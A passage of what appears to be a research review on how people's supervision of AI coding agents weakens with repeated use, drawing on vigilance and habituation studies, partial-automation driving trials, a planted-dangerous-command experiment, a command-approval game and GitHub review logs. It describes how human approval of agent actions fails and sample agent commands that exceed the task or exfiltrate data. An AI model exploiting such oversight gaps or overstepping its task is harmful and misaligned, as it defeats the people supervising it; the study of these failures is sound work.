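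Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including pairing searchers, forcing slower responses and using images with more than one target. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. The equivalent for an agent's user would be an occasional batch of work with known errors planted in it. Planted errors, suggested earlier as a test of reviewers' attention, might therefore also help restore it, though users would probably reject more correct work.

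### A response that has become automatic

In the flight simulation, people had to remember to look at the automation. Forgetting to look is less of a problem with a permission prompt, because it shows the user the question. The danger there is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that is repeated without consequence.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied how people habituate to computer security warnings over days and weeks. They first recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined with repetition, though much less when the warnings changed their appearance, and partly recovered between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less as the weeks passed,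 but the decline was much smaller for warnings that changed their appearance.

These results are hard to explain by saying that people came to think the risk was lower, because they learned nothing new about the danger overnight and changing how a warning looks doesn't make an app more dangerous. Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to isolating an automatic response, but it doesn't separate that response completely from attention, because the laboratory measures were measures of attention. The field experiment leaves more room for other explanations, since people who install several apps without trouble may also come to believe that the warnings are exaggerated.

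The results fit the experience of the practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed, who stopped caring about permission requests that were all alike. If people habituate to the look of a prompt, a hundred requests to run harmless commands could weaken a user's response to a request to migrate the production database, even if the user has formed no opinion about migrations. Varying the design might slow habituation, but even warnings that changed lost some of their effect over three weeks. Asking less often about harmless actions addresses the cause more directly.

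Speed is another sign of an automatic response. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom saw a target responded faster and missed many of the targets that did appear. They missed fewer when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had often noticed the target but responded too quickly. Wolfe and colleagues later found that forcing people to slow down did not help, which seems to conflict with this explanation. Perhaps hasty answers cause many misses in some tasks, and incomplete searches cause more in others.

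If haste is the cause, an undo button would help a user who realizes a second too late what she has approved. If the action is irreversible, the button would help only if the software waited before carrying it out.

### Four weeks with a partly automated car

All three mechanisms can operate together in everyday use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by lending people cars for four weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. The car's adaptive cruise control managed speed and distance. A second system, Pilot Assist, also kept the car centered in its lane. Drivers still had to watch the road and correct the car.

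IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers became more likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Driving with both hands off the wheel was over 12 times as likely with Pilot Assist, once drivers were used to it, as in manual driving. With cruise control alone, disengagement was no higher than in manual driving. A U.S. Department of Transportation account of the project, which covers 20 volunteers in two types of vehicle, also reports that disengagement grew with use.

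*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the Volvo study to 29 drivers in three groups. Only groups B and C are new, because group A supplied the data for the 2021 paper. Analysts used video to code how often drivers on limited-access roads, such as highways, handled phones or controls, ate, groomed themselves or did similar things. The table gives the share of driving time these distractions took up and the total hours of Pilot Assist use analyzed.

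| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
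| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted under Pilot Assist than in manual driving, as one would expect with an unfamiliar machine. In the second half of the trial they were more than three times as distracted as in the first. But these figures come from little driving. Group B's rate for the last two weeks is based on about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use among ten people, and the increase in group A's overall distraction was not statistically significant. Group A did significantly more eating, grooming and similar activities, and more driving with both hands off the wheel. Group B kept its hands on the wheel almost all the time, even as its other distractions increased.

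The short driving times also make it hard to see the change as justified recalibration. In the first two weeks, group A's drivers averaged less than ten minutes each with Pilot Assist in the analyzed footage. They had more experience than that, because the analysis left out other roads, low speeds and unclear video. But even from a few uneventful hours, drivers would learn almost nothing about failures that happen once in thousands of miles. A failure at highway speed would also have done as much harm in week four as in week one.

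Group C was highly distracted from the start, so experience with the car cannot explain its behavior. Its drivers used Pilot Assist much more than the other groups did. Their training emphasized the benefits of the systems, whereas the earlier training had emphasized operating conditions and limits. Volvo had also updated the software twice by then, first changing how the steering behaved and later the warnings to drivers who let go of the wheel. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. The way someone introduces a tool may affect how closely people watch it from the first day, before they have any record to judge it by.

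Participants also used the automation slightly less in the second half of the trial than in the first, so they had not simply become more enthusiastic about delegating. How much people delegate and how closely they watch the automation can change in different directions.

A related study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, which covers both studies, reports that drivers soon learn to work around the systems' safeguards. In a version that the Colorado Department of Transportation published, David Harkey, the institute's president, says that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the steering wheel, they will do exactly that. Nudging the wheel is like clicking "approve", since the software accepts either one even if the person hasn't looked at anything.

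The driver studies most resemble ordinary use of an agent, because people used a real product for weeks and chose when to switch it on. They also provide the weakest evidence about why behavior changed. The drivers may have thought the car safer than before, paid less attention for other reasons, or fallen into a routine. Video of their hands and phones cannot distinguish these explanations.

### What the mechanisms predict for risk tiers

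Each mechanism would leave a different pattern in the way a user treats her tasks.

| Mechanism | Closest evidence | Expected change in the user's tiers | What might restore review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate of the risk | Gambles learned from experience; near-misses | She openly moves tasks to a lower tier, by changing a rule or turning on auto-approve | A visible failure, a pooled error rate, or treating near-misses as failures |
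| Less attention | Flight simulation; searches for rare targets | Her rules stay the same, but she reads less when busy and misses more of the rare errors | Time with no competing work, or planted errors with feedback |
| Automatic response | Security warnings | Her rules stay the same, but she approves all similar-looking prompts quickly, whatever the task | Fewer prompts, a break from them, or a changed design |

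The predictions also differ on criticality. A user whose estimate has fallen may still consider the size of the possible loss and keep reviewing migrations after she stops reviewing help pages. If her response has become automatic, criticality has no influence unless the prompt for a critical task looks or behaves differently from the others. The attention explanation predicts an effect between these two, since rewards improved the search for rare targets but did not outweigh the effect of frequency.

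The developer approves migrations within seconds but has kept the rule that sends them to her, which fits an automatic response better than a considered change of mind. She could check by asking herself what the last migration did. If she can't say, she did not review it, but if she can explain it accurately, she may just have become faster at reading scripts. Asking her how often the agent makes mistakes would reveal much less, because she could give a sensible answer and still approve every prompt without reading it.

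A written rule should also work differently against each mechanism. It can stop a lower estimate from turning into a lower tier, at least until the user changes the rule, but it can't by itself make her read the actions it sends her. If it sends her too many harmless ones, it could even make habituation worse.

### Where agents differ from these machines

Each machine in these studies did one fixed job, so the studies cannot show whether trust earned on one kind of task spreads to another. The odds behind a button also never changed, so the result of each press was evidence about the next. An AI agent, by contrast, may reword a help page and rewrite refund logic on the same day, and a new model may be running by the following week.

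This variety might help users stay alert. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored a machine better when its reliability alternated, and an agent that is good at some tasks and poor at others might have a similar effect. But the user would probably have to notice the poor work. If the agent's mistakes on hard tasks look as polished as its successes on easy ones, its reliability will seem constant.

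Errors were also easier to recognize in the older studies. A gambler saw the points disappear, and a searcher who looked directly at a gun in an X-ray image could often identify it. The shop's developer could read a reporting query line by line and still not realize that it counts some orders twice. More attention would not be enough if she lacked the knowledge or the tests to recognize the error, so remedies that worked for screeners may work less well for code reviewers.

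Unlike in the other studies, the machine changed during the Volvo trial, which shows how hard the effects of change are to study. The first update kept the automatic steering active through some curves and past some exits where it had previously cut out. Such an improvement could make people less watchful by removing small reminders of the system's limits. The data give little sign of this effect, since group B drove after the update and began almost as attentively as group A, but the groups were too small to rule it out.

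Finally, most participants had no levels of review to change. The experimenter told them what to monitor, and they could not write a standing rule or decide to check every tenth item. Drivers could choose when to use Pilot Assist, but its warnings and their duty to supervise it were fixed. The longest of these studies lasted four weeks. The studies measured choices between gambles, missed targets, attention to warnings and whether drivers had their hands on the steering wheel. None observed people moving their own kinds of work from one level of review to another.

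## Controlled studies of people supervising AI agents

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, people supervised an AI agent or received advice from a language model several times in a row. The researchers controlled what the AI got wrong, so they could count the errors people missed, which is rarely possible in ordinary use. Most experiments took place in a single sitting.

### One dangerous prompt per session

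Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real request. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

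The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people supervise an agent less carefully as they see more uneventful prompts. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts. They also had little to lose by skipping the review, because nobody depended on the test environment and *L* was therefore close to zero.

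Some testers may not have recognized the danger. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart. The difference matters because someone who seldom uses a command line could read a destructive command carefully and still approve it.

### How far the decline can be trusted

Anthropic does not report how it chose the position of the dangerous prompt. Each tester saw only one such prompt, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late. Only testers with long sessions could see the dangerous prompt after 50 others, and these testers may have differed from the rest. For example, they may have been quicker to approve, or their tasks may have needed more commands. Choosing a random position within each session would not remove this difference. A stronger design would give every tester at least 60 prompts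 and randomly place the same dangerous command early or late.

The number of testers behind the 5% figure is also missing. If the catch rate in the middle of sessions was between 5% and 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that at most about 300 testers saw the dangerous prompt late in a session. If 15 of 300 testers caught it, 5% would be a fairly solid estimate, but if 2 of 40 did, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which would mean no decline.

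The rate at which the testers rejected harmless commands is also missing. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch as many dangerous ones as these testers did.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. It reports in the same article that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic had already argued in March, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), that frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic chose which results to publish and stood to gain from a low human catch rate.

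In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people cannot safely approve an action every few steps. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The experiment on human reviewers also needs independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the shop's database migrations.

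### When a third of the commands are threats

People did far better in a browser game in which they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026) analyzed more than 40,000 runs of the game and 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of the threats.

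The low-prevalence effect described earlier would produce a gap in this direction. But the two studies differ in much more than rarity.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Wauters's game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| What people knew | That someone was evaluating them | That some commands were threats |
| Cost of a mistake | None reported | Lost points and a pause of a few seconds |
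| Participants | Paid testers | People who chose to play |
| Dangerous commands caught | 13.6% | About 66% |

The commands differed as well. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that reads stored passwords for a cloud service. The obviously destructive commands are probably the closest match to Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" ones, and for those the gap is even wider, with players catching about 88% compared with Anthropic's figure of 13.6%.

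Some players caught threats by blocking almost everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Such caution is workable when a third of commands are threats. If only one command in a thousand were a threat, a user who blocked a fifth of the safe commands would block about 200 of them for each threat she encountered.

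Measuring how the rarity of dangerous commands affects people's watchfulness would require giving similar people the same commands and instructions and changing only the share that is dangerous. Experiments often make errors common because studying rare ones requires many more participants or much longer sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a trial of user-written rules, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had authorized. Such experiments may make people look more watchful than they are at work.

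The game also shows that it can be hard to tell from a prompt how critical an action is. Players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, approving it 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script a project file defines under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its contents were visible in the log just above the prompt. A user who reads only the prompts with unfamiliar-looking commands would approve this one.

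Within a run, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then missed more toward the end. Wauters notes that they may have been hurrying to fit in extra commands before time ran out. Runs averaged only about ten decisions, so this is weak evidence about what happens over hundreds of prompts.

### When people learn how the AI did

Experience with an agent can also improve checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automated checks, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had actually performed.

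Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). About 91% did some checking beyond the required tests in each round, so they did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

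The improvement came under unusual conditions. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were defective, and participants received a report on the errors they had missed. One said the report made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Because every participant saw the report, the study cannot separate its effect from the effect of practice. The shop's developer gets no such report, and she may not learn in six months of use what these participants learned between rounds. Skill in Python was associated with finding more defects, but previous experience with agents was not.

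Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had checked well enough. They reported confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated tasks in which they missed the defect.

The order of tasks may also have mattered. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This would fit the idea that a single success can undo the alertness a failure creates, but the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, people were about as good at fixing silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

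Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people need to see outcomes before an assistant's track record affects them. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with an AI assistant, and others saw only a one-line hint. The assistant was either right about the first four questions or wrong about all four. Half the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the correct answer the student had felt surest of.

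| Share who gave up their correct answer after a discussion | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. A good record made people more willing to accept a wrong answer, but only if they knew the record was good.

Those who sided with the assistant were not necessarily careless. They had learned from feedback that their own confident answers were wrong on two of the first four questions, while the assistant had been right on all four. Assuming a uniform prior, the assistant's expected error rate after four correct answers is one in six, so trusting it more was reasonable, even though doing so could let an error through.

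In the second experiment, none of the 128 students were told the correct answers, and their reliance did not build up gradually. The assistant persuaded them on the last question about 90% of the time, whether it had been right about all, half or none of the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls when people see errors. If the same is true of agents, some users may check little from the start and so have little checking to give up. But these students were judging advice on puzzles they found hard, from a model instructed to persuade them, and had no actions to approve.

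Other studies of repeated use measure people's opinions of AI or their reliance on its advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whether or not it was personalized. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often outside the experiment relied more on its advice. Use may build reliance, or people inclined to rely on AI may use it more.

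### What people keep for themselves

Even as users become more comfortable with an agent, they may still want to make certain decisions themselves. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DoubleAgents*, using an agent that organizes university seminars by email. Ten people used it for an hour on each of two consecutive days, after half an hour of preparation. They scheduled four speakers simulated by a language model, and the agent learned from the participants' edits and rules as they worked.

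Between the first and second sessions, participants' reported reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 before the study to nearly 6.8 after it. They were much less comfortable letting it also send the emails, although that rating rose too, from about 3 to 4.3. The exception was emails asking a speaker to clarify something, which participants still wanted to check because the agent had to work out what was unclear and which question to ask.

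Participants also wanted the agent to stop and consult them when a reply raised something their rules did not cover, such as a request to speak by video. One participant said this feature allowed skimming elsewhere, which means the agent's judgment partly determines what the user reviews. In a separate test, the system correctly judged whether a reply needed the user's attention in 93 of 100 scenarios, so a user who read only the flagged replies could still miss some that mattered.

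Participants may have been right to rely on the agent more. They reported less effort on the second day, and several found that the drafts had come to match their own style. But Long and colleagues did not plant errors, so the ratings cannot show whether participants checked less or would have missed more errors. In three later trials of 4 to 12 days, two organizers used the system for real events. They had to approve every action, and the study did not measure how carefully they did so.

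Students in another study were similarly reluctant to let an agent send emails without asking. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students a 45-minute session with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage files and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

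In the task of writing to a professor, the agent sent the email without first showing it to the students. They gave this task the lowest rating for trust (3.10) and the highest for wanting to be asked (4.65), which averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 on the other four tasks. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 identified the missing confirmation as a risk. They were more willing to accept imperfect work than an irreversible step they had not approved.

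Stakes alone do not explain this. The highest-stakes task was finding the right version of an assignment to hand in, and students were content to let the agent do it without asking. But the agent only identified the file, so students could check its choice before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email was different because it could not be recalled and another person would see it, though their design cannot separate these factors from other differences between the tasks.

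The students said they wanted to confirm emails before they were sent, but they said this after an unpleasant surprise, and people who want a confirmation prompt may not read it. Anthropic's testers had a prompt for each command and approved most of the dangerous ones. A study could give the students their confirmation step and check after a hundred emails whether they still want it and still read what they approve.

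In an experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students sent an assistant slightly more messages for deletions than for updates, which seems to conflict with these preferences. But the students handled made-up records in a test application, and the page with the changed data usually opened after the assistant had acted, so they could look at the result, though the study did not record whether they did. All the students also completed the 16 tasks in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of experience from differences between the tasks.

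### From one session to several months

None of these experiments lasts long enough to show a user moving a task to a lower tier. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods for studying people and AI over time, notes that controlled studies typically last weeks and that participants drop out. In a three-week experiment, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a flattering chatbot increasingly used it to interpret their personal lives, but the trend did not differ significantly from the trend among people with less flattering versions. The experiment concerned personal questions and gave participants no work to review.

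A decline within one session could have a different cause from a decline over months. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester may be tired or bored, and a night's sleep might restore some attention. In the study of security warnings described earlier, attention partly recovered between days. But someone who has decided that a task no longer needs review would skip the review even when rested.

Researchers could distinguish a temporary decline from a lasting one by planting a dangerous command early and late in sessions spread over several months. If users caught 17% of the early commands in every session, the decline would be temporary. If the early catch rate also fell from month to month, the decline would be at least partly lasting, though the researchers would still need to check whether the agent had become more reliable. They would also have to plant several kinds of command, because an overall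 decline would not show whether users had become less careful with help pages, migrations or both.

A temporary decline in review can have lasting effects if a user who is tired of prompts turns on auto-approve and leaves it on. It can also affect tasks she rarely does, such as a database migration late in a long afternoon of harmless commands. Running migrations at the start of a session might help, but not if she has stopped reading them altogether.

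## Records of use: settings, approvals and code reviews

Logs of ordinary use cover far more people than the experiments do, and they follow real work over months. Nobody planted errors in that work, though, so the logs show what users approved but not which errors they missed. The most informative records are Anthropic's logs of Claude Code and the public history of GitHub, a website where developers store code and review proposed changes.

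Claude Code's logs show whether a whole session ran without permission prompts, and GitHub's history shows how reviewers responded to successive pull requests. Neither source records the risk tiers users assign to tasks.

### Auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the auto-approve figures in the first section, covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

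Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more reserved about the same data, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The switch to auto-approve could by itself account for much of the rise in interruptions. Users who see permission prompts can stop an action by refusing it, but users on auto-approve have to interrupt. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. If each turn with prompts contained three of them, users would refuse at least one in about 20% of those turns. Moving a fifth of all sessions to auto-approve would then remove refusals from about 4% of turns, which equals the increase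 in interruptions. Anthropic does not give the number of prompts per turn, so it is unclear whether experienced users stop the agent more often than new users, less often, or equally often but at a different moment.

The reasons for interrupting give only partial support to Anthropic's interpretation. The company had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
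|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% |

A user who interrupts to correct the agent has been following its work, but one who interrupts because it is slow may not have read any of it. None of the listed reasons is about danger, although the corrections, or the 32% of interruptions that the list leaves out, could include responses to dangerous actions. If corrections made up the same share of interruptions at every level of experience, they would have risen from 1.6% of turns to 2.9% as users gained experience. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely anyone watches.

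Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees seem justified in intervening less, at least as far as reliability is concerned. Anthropic interprets more interruptions by its customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its staff as a sign of a better tool. Both interpretations are plausible, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight because it doesn't establish either one on its own.

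Independent logs show less change over time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 open-source developers who had chosen to publish records of their work with coding agents. In Claude Code sessions, these developers interrupted 4.5% of turns. After another 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Both rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

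These developers therefore objected about as often as before, even as they handed over more of the coding. But the trend is measured over calendar time rather than by each person's experience, so newcomers could hide a decline in objections among long-time users. People who install a tool to record what their agents do may also be more careful than most.

Users objected often, and at similar rates, whether the agent had written nearly all of the code or only part of it. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in code that agents had written almost entirely, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents had written together. The difference may partly reflect different projects, but it suggests that users can object often and still miss errors that don't show when the program runs.

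### What users put in their settings

Settings record a user's decision more directly than interruptions do, because the user has to choose a rule or a mode. Anthropic reported in August that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

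Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent in practice, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule has one that permits practically anything. If they are shares of those with a rule, about 24% of users have a rule that broad.

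A broad rule can reclassify tasks that the user never considered. Suppose the developer at the online shop is tired of approving reporting queries, which her agent runs as Python scripts, so she allows all Python programs. If the agent later writes a database migration in Python, it will run without a prompt unless another rule requires one. She has decent evidence that the agent is good at reporting queries, but her rule also puts migrations in the lowest tier.

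In this case her rule covers more than she intended, and she hasn't misjudged the risk of a migration or become used to approving one. Anthropic says that many users set up such rules for convenience while working with manual approval. To avoid this problem, a user could allow one named script instead of a whole language, and check that the agent can't rewrite the script.

Users also turned off prompts in other ways. By June, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% is a better measure of what people were doing at the time, because the 62% includes anyone who had ever done either. Allow-rules also accumulate, since a rule written in January still counts in June unless somebody deletes it.

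Bypassing permissions can be sensible in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent cannot reach anything valuable. An error there does little damage, but it could do enormous damage in a session with the password to a production database. Anthropic's figures do not separate these situations, so they cannot show how many of the sessions without prompts were reckless. The figures also come from a company with an interest in promoting auto mode, as noted earlier.

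### Commands and plans

Users reject plans much more often than commands. In the same August article, Anthropic reported that users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that the agent's requests to leave plan mode and start working made up 0.1% of its actions but were the last action before 14.7% of interruptions.

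A plan combines many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them, so the thirteenfold difference in rejection rates does not mean that users read plans thirteen times as carefully. If a plan contained 16 decisions, and users objected to each as often as they object to a command, they would reject 39% of plans without paying closer attention.

Plans also cover things users tend to have opinions about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users often reject a plan just to explain what they want, and this wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried out the plan yet.

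The low rejection rate for commands is weak evidence of carelessness, because if 97% of commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. Its better evidence for this is the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

The approval rate rose from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March to 97% in August. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The spread of allow-rules probably doesn't explain the rise, because people tend to write rules for commands they always approve, which should leave less routine prompts and a lower approval rate. Some users also moved to auto mode during those months, and those who stayed with manual prompts may have differed from them.

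The shop's developer may catch a bad migration more easily by reading the plan than by reading the prompt that starts it. The plan can name the columns the migration will delete, while the prompt may show only the name of a script. She still has to check that the script follows the plan.

### Other explanations for the rise in auto-approve

Anthropic's curve compares users at different levels of experience, so it could rise because some users leave, even if nobody's habits change. Suppose that 40% of newcomers use auto-approve in 44% of their sessions and the rest use it in 4%, for an average of 20%. If only the first group continues to 750 sessions, the average there is 44%. Comparing the early and later sessions of people who reached 750 would show how much of the rise comes from other users leaving.

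Users who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual. The study, published in February, covers users who joined after the previous September 19, so they had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. A developer who uses an agent twice a week might take seven years to reach 750. Session counts, used as a measure of experience, may therefore partly reflect how intensively someone works.

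When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code required approval by default, so new users started with prompts and could change the setting mainly to get fewer. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from people who wanted auto-approve from the beginning but took a while to find it.

Auto mode later became the default, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that this now applies to every plan. A further rise in sessions without prompts would therefore reflect the company's choice more than its users' experience.

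The agent and its tasks also changed. In Anthropic's study of sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, success rates rose, which is a reason to check less. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Errors in operating software can reach customers directly, so users may have been delegating more critical work as the agent became more reliable.

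In the same study, users who appeared to be experts in a task let the agent take about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices. Their sessions also had verifiable signs of success about twice as often. Users who give an agent more freedom can therefore be those who know the work well, though Claude judged both the expertise and the success from the same transcripts.

Full auto-approve applies to a session rather than a kind of task, which is the most serious limit on using it to study risk tiers. The developer could sensibly use it for every session about help pages and never for migrations. Her auto-approve rate could then rise just because a larger share of her sessions were about help pages. Another user with the same rate might be running migrations unattended.

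Data from other companies' software roughly show how human involvement varies by type of task. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic suggests the share may be lower on complex tasks because approving every step is impractical when there are many, and because experienced users may bring the harder tasks. A complex task is not necessarily a critical one, since a large program written for private use is fairly harmless. Still, these figures give no sign that people concentrate their checking on the hardest work.

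### Reviewers who see agents' code repeatedly

Reviewing code is a separate task from approving commands, and someone can be careful with one and careless with the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved some kind of action without close review. GitHub keeps a dated record of every formal review, so researchers can study how code reviewers behave.

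Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. These reviewers had written 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, for projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The researchers compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half, and also sorted the reviews into ten groups by experience.

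| Measure | Comparison | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the code | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approve the code | First and last tenths | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | First and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from pull request to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

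Approvals became more common while comments fell by 22%. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in their later half, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of all reviews were approvals.

To form the tenths, Yu and colleagues numbered each review by its place in the reviewer's sequence, then sorted the numbers into ten groups. Their description doesn't make clear whether they sorted the plain numbers or divided each person's sequence into ten parts. If they sorted the plain numbers, the last group would contain only heavy reviewers, because someone with ten reviews has no fiftieth. Approval could then appear to rise with experience just because heavy reviewers approve more. If they divided each person's sequence, everyone would contribute to every group.

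The results suggest that the groups were made by dividing each person's sequence. The average approval rate is 29.3% in the first five groups and 36.7% in the last five, very close to the rates for the two halves. The rates would probably not match so well if the groups mixed light and heavy reviewers differently. The comparison of halves is still safer, because it compares each reviewer with her own earlier behavior. Its result barely changes when every reviewer has equal weight, with approval rising from 30.5% in the first half to 36.6% in the second.

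The increase between the first and last tenths (14.5 percentage points) is larger than the increase between halves (6.7 points) mostly because it compares the two ends of the same trend. A steady rise of 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last would produce a difference of about 8 points between the halves.

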